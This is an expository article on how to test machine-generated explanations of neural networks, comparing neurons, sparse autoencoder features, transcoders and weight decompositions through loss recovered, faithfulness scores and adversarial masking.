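# Testing machine-generated explanations of neural networks without trusting their units

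## What is being checked, and why not trust the units?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the parts inside a neural network turn its input into its output. People used to write these explanations by hand, a few at a time, but language models now write many of them. A program finds an internal part that seems to matter, and a language model uses the texts that activate that part to generate an English sentence about what it does. Checking whether the sentence is true is hard, and it is harder because researchers disagree about what the parts of a network are. An explanation of a part that plays no distinct role in the network can still read well and earn a high score.

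### Weights, activations and units

A language model asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" might reach "Austin" by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Or it might have stored Dallas and Austin as a pair, and answer without using Texas. A mechanistic claim states which internal computation produces the behavior, so it must distinguish between these two cases even though the answer is the same.

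The usual kind of language model, a transformer, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The model uses these weights to compute activations, which are numbers that change with the input. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token position separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. A neuron is a single hidden value inside the MLP, and its activation sets how much of one fixed vector the MLP adds to the residual stream.

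The model's final output is a probability for every possible next token. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, measures how far a second set of predictions $q$ differs from a first set $p$, and is zero only when they agree. A simplified stand-in for the model can have a lower loss than the model while copying it poorly. Suppose the correct next token is "Austin", and the full model gives Austin 0.8 and Houston 0.2, while the stand-in gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The stand-in's loss is 0.01, against 0.22 for the full model, but its KL divergence from the full model is 0.43.

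A neuron that responds to Texas may also respond to something unrelated, so neurons may not be the right parts to describe, though they seem the natural choice. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. On this view, the meaningful parts are features, which are properties of the input, such as "this concerns Texas", that each correspond to a direction in the space of activations.

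A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to find such directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. The encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a long list of non-negative coefficients $z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Training minimizes $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, often with a penalty on nonzero coefficients. The columns of $W_{dec}$ form the dictionary. For example, the activation at the word "Dallas" might be rebuilt from a large amount of a "Texas" entry, some of a "big city" entry and little else.

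Unlike an SAE, which rewrites an activation, a transcoder imitates a computation by learning to reproduce an MLP's output from its input through sparse features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model", which researchers study as a proxy for the original.

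Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, plus a small remainder, and train these pieces so that only a few matter on any one input. In their four-layer model of 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces stayed in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. For the Dallas question, one would hope to find a piece that maps any state to its capital.

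Neurons, dictionary features and weight components are three kinds of unit. A decomposition divides a network into units. A circuit is a small graph whose nodes are units and whose edges are the influences between them.

### What a machine-generated claim looks like

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the Dallas question. A language model had already written 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and the pipeline had kept the one that best allowed another model to predict the neuron's activations. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer. The researchers then chose 23 of these with telling descriptions, which fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One neuron in the "say a capital" group has the description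 "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

They also tested the explanation by strengthening or weakening each group. This changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups (all but "state"), and weakening the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, scaling only the neuron just described changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

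This is good work, and it is well tested for a machine-assisted claim. It repeats an explanation that Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave in 2025 for another model, using cross-layer transcoder features. The agreement supports the two-step explanation, but it doesn't help decide whether networks are made of neurons or of dictionary features, because the same explanation was found using both.

A label's score typically measures how well the description predicts when its unit will fire. It does not measure how well the unit fits the network. Suppose that two features with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ always occur together, with equal strength $z$. The activation is then $z d_1 + z d_2$, and a dictionary with the single entry $d_1 + d_2$ rebuilds it exactly as well as one with separate entries for $d_1$ and $d_2$, using one active entry instead of two. If later layers use the two directions for different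 purposes, the merged unit is a bad one, yet it is easy to label accurately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, states more generally that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always co-occur without further assumptions.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random seed and the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and found that just 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that features of a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, while the smaller one leaves some features out, so neither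 is a complete list of indivisible features.

Results from Gerasimov and colleagues make the same instability look less serious. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. As a group, they spanned much the same subspace in each run, which suggests that the network has real structure there, which each SAE divides into different features. However, unstable features also get fluent labels. Perfect label scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features, so a perfect score is evidence that a feature is reproducible, but it falls well short of a guarantee.

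Even when a unit is sound, its description can leave out what the unit does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description covers what activates the neuron but never mentions "John". A circuit can also seem more complete than it is. On "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues found six labelled weight components that by themselves raise the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895, but this account fails when an adversary partly reactivates components that were supposed to be unimportant.

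### The dispute over units

Researchers use learned dictionaries because neurons don't match meaningful concepts well, a mismatch that Ameisen and colleagues call a major impediment to the field. They report that cross-layer transcoders, one kind of learned dictionary, give circuits that are more compact and easier to read, enough to justify the compute needed to train them. But replacing neurons with transcoders loses fidelity. On an 18-layer model, their largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. That set excluded prompts that were easy for the original model. They can add correction terms that restore the outputs exactly for a single prompt, but they note that this does not make the mechanisms the same.

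Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder has a different architecture from the network it replaces, and often a much wider one, so it can carry out computations that the original could not. Their weight components are another set of coordinates for the original weights, and any combination of them is a network that the original architecture could implement. This is an advantage, but the method assumes that the network is modular and that simple pieces are rank-one matrices that matter on few inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call these measures of simplicity proxies and do not think they are optimal. The evidence also comes from a very small model.

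Neurons are again being proposed as units of explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, taken separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained obscure. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer architectures may explain the gap, but so may a different standard for what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure changes with such thresholds.

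Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in a Qwen model raised the loss by 2.9%. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, where each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. Research agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model could use these to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows program, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

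Objections came quickly. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that 23 open models need if loss may rise by up to 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both sides can cite this result, but the number matters more to somebody who wants to read the computation, because an explanation of one token that involves 286,000 neurons is not short.

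Part of the disagreement over neurons and SAE features comes from where the neurons were measured. Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller when they took neurons at the hidden values inside the MLP instead of at its output, where earlier comparisons with SAEs had taken them. A better method for ranking neurons closed the remaining gap to SAE features. A comparison that depends this much on where neurons are measured is a poor basis for trusting any kind of unit in advance.

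### Scoring without choosing the units first

One can still compare explanations while the dispute goes on, provided the score refers to something that all of them have to get right. Arora and colleagues used a test of this sort on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars …", where the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the model's preference for the correct verb form. Keep the units of a circuit $C$ as they are, set every other unit to its average value, and compute

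$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with all units averaged out. A circuit that preserves the full preference scores 1. The formula works for neurons and for dictionary features alike, and a defender of either can lose.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on explanations that look plausible even for random networks, treats an explanation as a simplified model that must answer questions about the network. It describes any interpretability task by a distribution over questions, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. A check is then unit-independent to the extent that one can fix the questions and the measure of error before choosing a decomposition. Such a check is scored in outputs, loss, bits or the results of interventions. Any explanation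 of the Dallas circuit can be tested on what the model answers if Dallas becomes Oakland, but only an explanation that contains feature 4,112 can be tested on whether that feature fires on a given passage. Label scores are averages over questions of the second kind.

Four families of check come close to the definition, and each has an assumption left over.

| Family | What the score measures | What it still assumes | How that can tilt the result |
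|---|---|---|---|
| Performance recovery | Loss or KL divergence when the explanation stands in for the part it explains | A data distribution, and a rule for filling in what the explanation leaves out | A circuit can look complete on questions about state capitals and fail on other text |
| Causal intervention | Change in output after someone replaces an internal value | A place to intervene, and a value to put there | Swapping a whole layer's activation may change more than "Texas"; swapping one neuron may change less |
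| Prediction of new behavior | An observer's accuracy on altered inputs | A predictor, human or machine, and a choice of inputs | An observer who knows the state capitals can predict "Austin" without the explanation |
| Description length | Bits needed for the explanation and for what it leaves unexplained | A code | A code with short names for neurons makes neuron circuits look simple |

Some of these assumptions are stronger than others. A data distribution is easy to state and change, though it matters more than it may seem. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) responded to the two Goodfire pieces by pointing to the role of the data in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, and inneratom-ai found an example in two mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the model routes to them, but they looked almost as selective when a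 simple clustering program grouped the same tokens, so much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were grouped.

Specifying where to intervene comes closer to the disputed question, because saying where the "Texas" value sits already says something about units. Dictionaries divide up activations and parameter decomposition divides up weights, so the two methods share no internal site where the same swap could be made. A fair comparison between them therefore has to use the outputs.

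Comparing methods by counting units also requires assuming that the units are comparable, but one transcoder feature and one weight component are different amounts of machinery. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders under three definitions of sparsity, and their components gave a better trade-off between sparsity and loss under all three. When they matched the objectives used to train and evaluate the methods, their components no longer did better under every definition.

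## How much of the model's performance does the explanation recover?

If an explanation of part of a network is right, a copy of the network in which that part does only what the explanation describes should behave like the original. The simplest check is to run such a copy and compare its loss, or its whole set of predictions, with the original's. With an SAE, one replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with the reconstruction $\hat h$ and runs the later layers from there. With a transcoder, one replaces an MLP's output with the transcoder's. With a parameter decomposition, one runs the network with only some of its weight components switched on.

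This check tests the units, not the English labels that a language model writes for them. A dictionary with a wrong label on every entry gets the same score as one with the right labels.

### Loss recovered

Loss comes in nats when the logarithm is the natural one, and it is hard to know whether an increase of, say, 0.13 nats is large. The usual remedy is to compare it with the damage from deleting the part altogether. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on SAE design, describes three runs over the same text: one with the original activations, one with the SAE's reconstructions, and one with zeros in their place. The score is the share of the damage that the reconstruction avoids:

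$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the copy has the same loss as the original, and 0 means that the explanation does no better than the baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a score below 0 means the explanation does worse than zeros would. The score can also exceed 1 if a poor copy happens to have a lower loss than the original.

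The four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed into weight components makes a good worked example. Its loss is 2.71. A helper network estimates, for every component and every token, how much the component matters on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their tests, they multiply each component by a random number between that estimate and 1, so that important components stay on and the rest are partly removed at random. The loss rises to 2.84. They don't report loss recovered, but one can work it out with uniform guessing as the baseline. The model chooses among 50,277 tokens, so a guesser has a loss of $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.83$, and

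$$\frac{10.83 - 2.84}{10.83 - 2.71} \approx 98.4\%.$$

Most of the 8.1 nats between guessing and the trained model are easy to recover. A language model learns early in training which tokens are common and which tend to follow which, and a poor copy can keep all of that while losing much of what the model learned later. The result above therefore doesn't show that the explanation is nearly complete.

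### Pretraining compute recovered

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with an SAE of 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline of zeros. They proposed instead measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model as good as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

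Bushnaq and colleagues use a version of this measure that needs no extra training runs. They find the point on the original model's training curve where its loss matched the copy's, and report the percentage of training completed by then. For the copy with a loss of 2.84, this is 26.9%. The table shows all their masking modes, with loss recovered calculated as above.

| Which weight components stay on | Loss | Loss recovered, against guessing | Pretraining compute recovered |
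|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Important ones, and a random part of the others | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The modes differ by less than four points in loss recovered and by a factor of ten in compute, and they test different claims. The first row leaves out only the small remainder that the components fail to cover, so 82.4% shows how closely the components add up to the original weights. It doesn't show that a few of them are enough for any one token. The third row tests the claim that about 205 components per token are enough, and the figure there is 11.8%. The random test does better because a component with an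 importance of 0 still runs at half strength on average.

One defense of the low numbers is that Bushnaq and colleagues trained for random and worst-case removal but not for the last four rows. They say that adding those rows to the training objective would have made near-perfect scores on them trivial to get. The copy would then have scored better without capturing any more of the original computation.

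They also compare their 8 to 27% with the 10% for GPT-4, the only other published figure they knew of, and note that they replaced a whole model while Gao and colleagues replaced one layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. That assumption probably fails, because the small model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or some 780 per parameter, when a common rule of thumb for the best use of compute is about 20. Its loss curve is therefore likely to be flat by the end of training, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in equivalent compute, which lowers the percentage. A second effect raises it. The learning rate was still high a quarter of the way through training, and loss usually drops as the rate comes down, so a model trained from scratch on 27% of the budget would likely have beaten 2.84. The difference between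 27% and 10% therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

### What else moves the score

Even when everyone uses zeros as the baseline, the score depends on which part of the model is zeroed. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, so zeroing it ruins the predictions, and Gao and colleagues argue that even a very poor explanation then scores well. Zeroing a single MLP does less damage because the rest of the model still works. Suppose that deleting one MLP raises the loss by only 0.5 nats. Replacing it with an explanation that raises the loss by 0.13 nats then recovers 74% of the loss, whereas the same 0.13 nats gave 98.4% when the baseline was guessing.

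*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoids baselines and reports the raw increase in loss for SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The increase was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on MLP or attention outputs, although all missed about the same fraction of the variance in what they reconstructed. So errors of similar relative size increase the loss more in the residual stream. The paper adds that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

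Raw increases in loss are a straightforward measure, but they are hard to compare between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports them for nine models. Splicing in an SAE raises the loss by about 0.08 nats both in GPT-2, whose own loss is 3.96, and in Gemma-2-9B, whose loss is 2.88, and by 0.24 in Pythia-6.9B. The two increases of 0.08 are not equivalent, because the models cut text into different tokens and the last hundredths of a nat are harder to gain in a better model. A variant of the experiment restores the activation's first principal component, the direction in which it varies most, instead of leaving it to the SAE. This made the increase 44% smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B, against 11% or less in the other eight models. Much of the SAE's apparent failure on Qwen therefore came from one direction, which the variant restores without explaining.

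The result also depends on the text used for the test. The 50% top-token agreement that Ameisen and colleagues reported comes from prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which traces circuits in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory task it studies, and on those prompts the replacement for the smallest model matched the original 98.7% of the time. The models and transcoders also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone, but these two figures don't show that replacement models in general have improved from 50% to nearly complete agreement.

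Agreement is easy to get on ordinary text because the preceding text nearly determines many tokens. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) explains a reasoning model by describing what extra training changed in a base model. Without any of those changes, the base model already picked the reasoning model's top token 60.8% of the time, so that is the baseline for an explanation's agreement on that text.

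Researchers also leave some tokens out of the score. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) discard the first two positions of every sequence in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop tokens whose activations are more than 20 times the usual size, nearly all of which come first in their sequence. This is reasonable because a few extreme values can distort an average, but the score then covers slightly less than the whole model.

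### One layer or all of them

Replacing more layers raises the loss further, and the increases don't simply add up. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each of the four MLPs in their small model. Replacing one MLP at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats on average. Replacing all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats, because each transcoder after the first received input that the earlier ones had distorted.

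Training transcoders on distorted input reduces the loss on such input, but they then do badly on clean input. Transcoders trained this way raised the loss by as little as 0.32 nats when tested on distorted input, but by 1.6 to 2.2 nats when each received the clean input that the original MLP would have had, which should be easier. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to correct each other's errors as well as imitate their own layers. Transcoders trained on clean input raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats on clean input, but by around 3 nats on distorted input. For the weight components, the increase differed by only about 0.1 nats between the two tests. Yet the best transcoders, tested as they had been trained, raised the loss by roughly half as much as the weight components did, so anyone who ran only that test would have picked the transcoders.

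Another simple check is to put some of the original layers back. If the replacements are compensating for one another, restoring an original layer may move the model's output further from the original's. *Transcoder Adapters* ran this check by replacing only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single one. Every partial replacement had a lower KL divergence from the original model than the full replacement did, which is consistent with each replacement reproducing what its own layer does.

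*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small with products of sparse ones. Errors accumulate across the 12 layers, and the resulting loss is 3.90. Fine-tuning the numbers in the sparse matrices, without adding any connections, lowers it to 3.44. The fine-tuned network predicts text much better, but it is unclear how much better it explains GPT-2. It may have moved closer to GPT-2 or become a somewhat different language model that also predicts well, and loss alone can't distinguish these cases. Its KL divergence from GPT-2 would be more informative.

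There is less evidence for larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports about 50% agreement when cross-layer transcoders replace all MLPs. An improved cross-layer transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A version that gives every layer the same number of active features leaves over 40% unexplained in some middle layers.

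Reconstruction error of this kind is much easier to compute than the error from running the replacement model, but the two can rank explanations differently. Gao and colleagues found that they fall together in a regular way as SAEs get bigger, provided that the number of active entries stays fixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a case where they disagree. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, about 50 per token, and trained a single linear map to correct the result. On Gemma 3 4B, the corrected neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. The pattern held in the other models they tried. Further correction terms improved the reconstruction but did not change the KL divergence.

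They think part of what transcoders capture makes no difference to the model's behavior. That may well be right, but the comparison was a little uneven, because they trained the correction partly on KL divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction error alone. Without the correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures. Either way, a replacement model that leaves 27% of the variance unexplained could be good or bad.

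### Why a good score is not enough

Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition. It does seem necessary, as long as some error is tolerated. A replacement that fails badly has missed mechanisms, invented some, or made small errors in every layer that grew on the way to the output. One can't tell from the score which of these happened, and nobody has a principled figure for how much recovery is enough. A claim about one behavior needs to recover the model's performance only on that behavior.

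Accurate reconstruction is not sufficient for a good explanation. In an extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry per token, because it would have an entry for everything, but it would have no structure. A more ordinary problem is that averaging the loss over tokens can hide a missing mechanism. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and that a decomposition loses this route, which raises the loss by 5 nats whenever the route is needed. The average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. The smallest increase in the table above is 200 times larger, so the missing mechanism would be undetectable at any score that researchers now achieve.

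Testing only on questions about state capitals would expose that gap, but it would miss a copy that had stored Dallas and Austin as a pair, since that copy could recover all of the loss. To tell the copy from the original, one has to change the state represented inside both networks and see whether the capital changes with it.

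## Can the parts called unimportant be removed in any combination?

A copy that stores Dallas and Austin as a pair can pass a performance test by storing answers, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case. For every input $x$ in a dataset, they make up a weight component $\theta_x$ that by itself gives the same output on $x$ as the whole network. They declare it important on $x$ and unimportant on every other input. They add one last component, equal to the original weights minus all the others, and declare it unimportant on every input. The components add up exactly to the original weights, and each input needs only one of them to recover the network's performance perfectly. But this decomposition is only a lookup table of the dataset. One could build it without looking inside the network, and it is no use on a new input.

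The usual test removes all the unimportant components at once. The lookup table is built to pass this test, but it fails when only some of them are removed. For example, a network with a single weight of 3 multiplies each of the four inputs in its dataset by 3. The lookup table has four components equal to 3, one for each input, and a fifth equal to −9, so they sum to 3. On the first input, that input's component gives the right output alone, and so do all five together. But keeping the second component as well as the first makes the weight 6, which doubles the output. Of the 16 ways to keep or remove the four unimportant components, only two give the right output.

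If a network doesn't use a component on some input, then turning that component on, off or partly on should not change the output, regardless of which other components are on. This also allows explanations of single prompts to be combined. Suppose one set of components explains the answer about Dallas and another explains an answer about Oakland. If unimportant components never interfere, a network that keeps both sets will answer both questions. We have no reason to expect this of the lookup table.

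The stricter requirement changes which components count as important. Suppose component A raises the model's score for "Austin" by 2 and component B lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant components at once could wrongly classify both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the score, so both are important under the stricter requirement. That seems right for a mechanistic claim, because the network carries out both computations, but including both makes the explanation longer.

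### From one combination to the worst one

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind. They trained components to add up to the original weights, used gradients to estimate which of them mattered most on each input, and ran the network with only the top few, so they tested a single combination per input. Each component also took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many to keep. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used much smaller components and removed the unimportant ones by random amounts, which would eventually cover every combination. Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks.

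Adversarial parameter decomposition, which produced the 67-million-parameter example in the previous sections, builds on the random version. Each of its components, $U_c V_c^\top$, reads the activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along one direction, $U_c$. There can be more components than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The leftover, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, can be a matrix of any complexity, so the real computation could happen there instead of in the components. To prevent this, the method treats the leftover as unimportant on every input and uses a penalty to keep it small.

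The helper network's estimate of a component's importance at a token, $g_c$, limits how much of the component one may remove there. A mask $m_c$ multiplies the component, with

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

If $g_c = 1$, the mask is 1 for any $r_c$, so the component keeps its full strength. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If $g_c = 0.4$, the component can lose at most 60% of its strength. Training runs the network with the masked weights and penalizes the KL divergence between its predictions and the original network's. A second penalty pushes the importances down. Without it, the helper network could pass every test by setting every importance to 1. A third penalty applies to components that are important very often, to break up those that combine unrelated functions.

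At an average token in the language model, the method is allowed to remove 9,767 of the 9,972 live components completely. There are $2^{9767}$ ways to keep or remove them, without counting partial removal, so the method samples combinations by choosing the $r_c$ in two ways, with equal weight in training. It draws every $r_c$ at random, and it also uses an adversary, an optimizer that repeatedly adjusts the $r_c$ to increase the KL divergence.

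Random masks are a weak test because the errors of different components tend to cancel out. Suppose 10,000 unimportant components each shift the score of one possible next token by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random masks will typically move the score by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the components that push down will move it by 50, enough to override almost any prediction. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, an adversary could later find masks that made the decomposition's predictions worse than random.

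### How the decomposition held up

Training uses only a few adversarial steps at a time, so Bushnaq and colleagues also ran fresh adversaries against the finished decomposition.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks on a random selection of the weight matrices give a divergence of about 0.24. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of about 8.1, assuming the original model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. After 20 steps, the masked model still resembles the original, and the text it generates is not complete nonsense. Somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, it becomes worse than the model that gives every token the same probability.

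An adversary can show that a damaging combination exists, but it can't rule one out, because a better adversary might find one it missed. Bushnaq and colleagues call their own optimizer relatively primitive. The figure of 0.83 is therefore only a lower limit on the damage that removing components called unimportant can do.

Formal verification can answer this question for some networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that finds circuits and proves that the output stays within a set bound when the parts outside the circuit take any values in a continuous range. Circuits from searches that tried only zeros or average values had low robustness over the same range. The verified circuits were fully robust and of comparable size, but finding them took more compute.

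The choice of test can also change the explanation of a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", six components promote "her". With random masks on the rest of the network, the probability of "her" was 0.969, higher than with the rest turned off. The same six components also predicted "her" in "The lady lost her crown", which was not used to choose them. But four adversarial steps on the original sentence reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005, because the six components don't suppress the parts of the network that promote other words. A search with random masks found 14 components, which failed just as badly under attack. A search that included an adversary found 150, which kept the probability at 0.443 under attack, still below the original 0.586.

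In a post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that this casts some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find, because those methods don't use an adversary. The doubt is reasonable when someone claims that a circuit is the whole computation, but less so when they claim only that it contributes. It is also unclear whether all 150 components belong in the explanation. The adversary could tune its masks to a single prompt, so some components may be included only because they block a contrived combination.

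### Is full robustness worth having?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not even desirable. When a network holds many circuits in superposition, the unused ones still add a little noise to the computation. The noise is harmless because it mostly cancels, as in the example with 10,000 components. An adversary can change the output by removing only the noise of one sign, but one would still like to call these circuits unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing instead whether a decomposition withstands the removals that someone might actually want to make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology.

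This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it probably doesn't excuse the figures in the table. The noise differs from one input to the next, so an adversary has to tune its masks to each input to exploit it. To prevent that, Bushnaq and colleagues made the adversary in these tests use the same $r_c$ for each component across a batch of 128 sequences. Values that line up the noise in one sequence should do little in the other 127, yet the divergence reached 40.2. Either the decomposition has systematic defects, or an adversary with tens of thousands of values to set can still fit the noise in 128 sequences. Applying the masks from one batch to new text could show which, since damage from tuned noise should mostly disappear while damage from systematic defects should remain. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible, but say they don't know how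 much robustness is needed for explanations of single prompts to add up.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) provide some evidence on removals that people might want to perform. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, they decompose only the part of a network that handles chosen inputs. On those inputs, an adversary attacks both the leftover and the unimportant components, while on other text the leftover stays fully on. They tested this on a 12-layer language model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Removing the components specific to these prompts erased the completions, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. They then swapped the output directions within two pairs of components, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The swap is a stronger result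 than the removal because training had not optimized for it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran a simpler version without the leftover or the other text. Its components reproduced both completions correctly, but removing them caused widespread damage elsewhere. A recovery score on the two prompts would not have revealed this problem. They note that short memorized phrases are an easy target, and they tried the swap on only those two pairs.

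A larger task was to extract the components that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The adversarial divergence was 0.45, with about 90 components active per token, and the run used about 7% as much compute as the full decomposition. That divergence is better than the full decomposition's, but it covers only one kind of text, and CSS may be easier to reproduce than the full mix.

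Even a perfect adversary would miss some mechanisms. Suppose a network reaches "Austin" by two routes, either of which is enough. A decomposition can then label the first route important and the second unimportant. As long as the first stays on, removing the second doesn't change the output, whichever other unimportant parts are removed with it. The explanation therefore passes the test while omitting a computation the network performs. Vigouroux and Sharkey raise this problem and say neither the full method nor their own has solved it. It may be worse in theirs, where the leftover can absorb the second route.

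The method has not worked well so far in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used it in *Weights Read and Write Features* to decompose one weight matrix in each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four passages on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, where guessing gives 20%. They also chose features from a separately trained SAE and deleted the weight components with the most influence on each. In both models, the effect was no more specific to the chosen feature than that of deleting random components.

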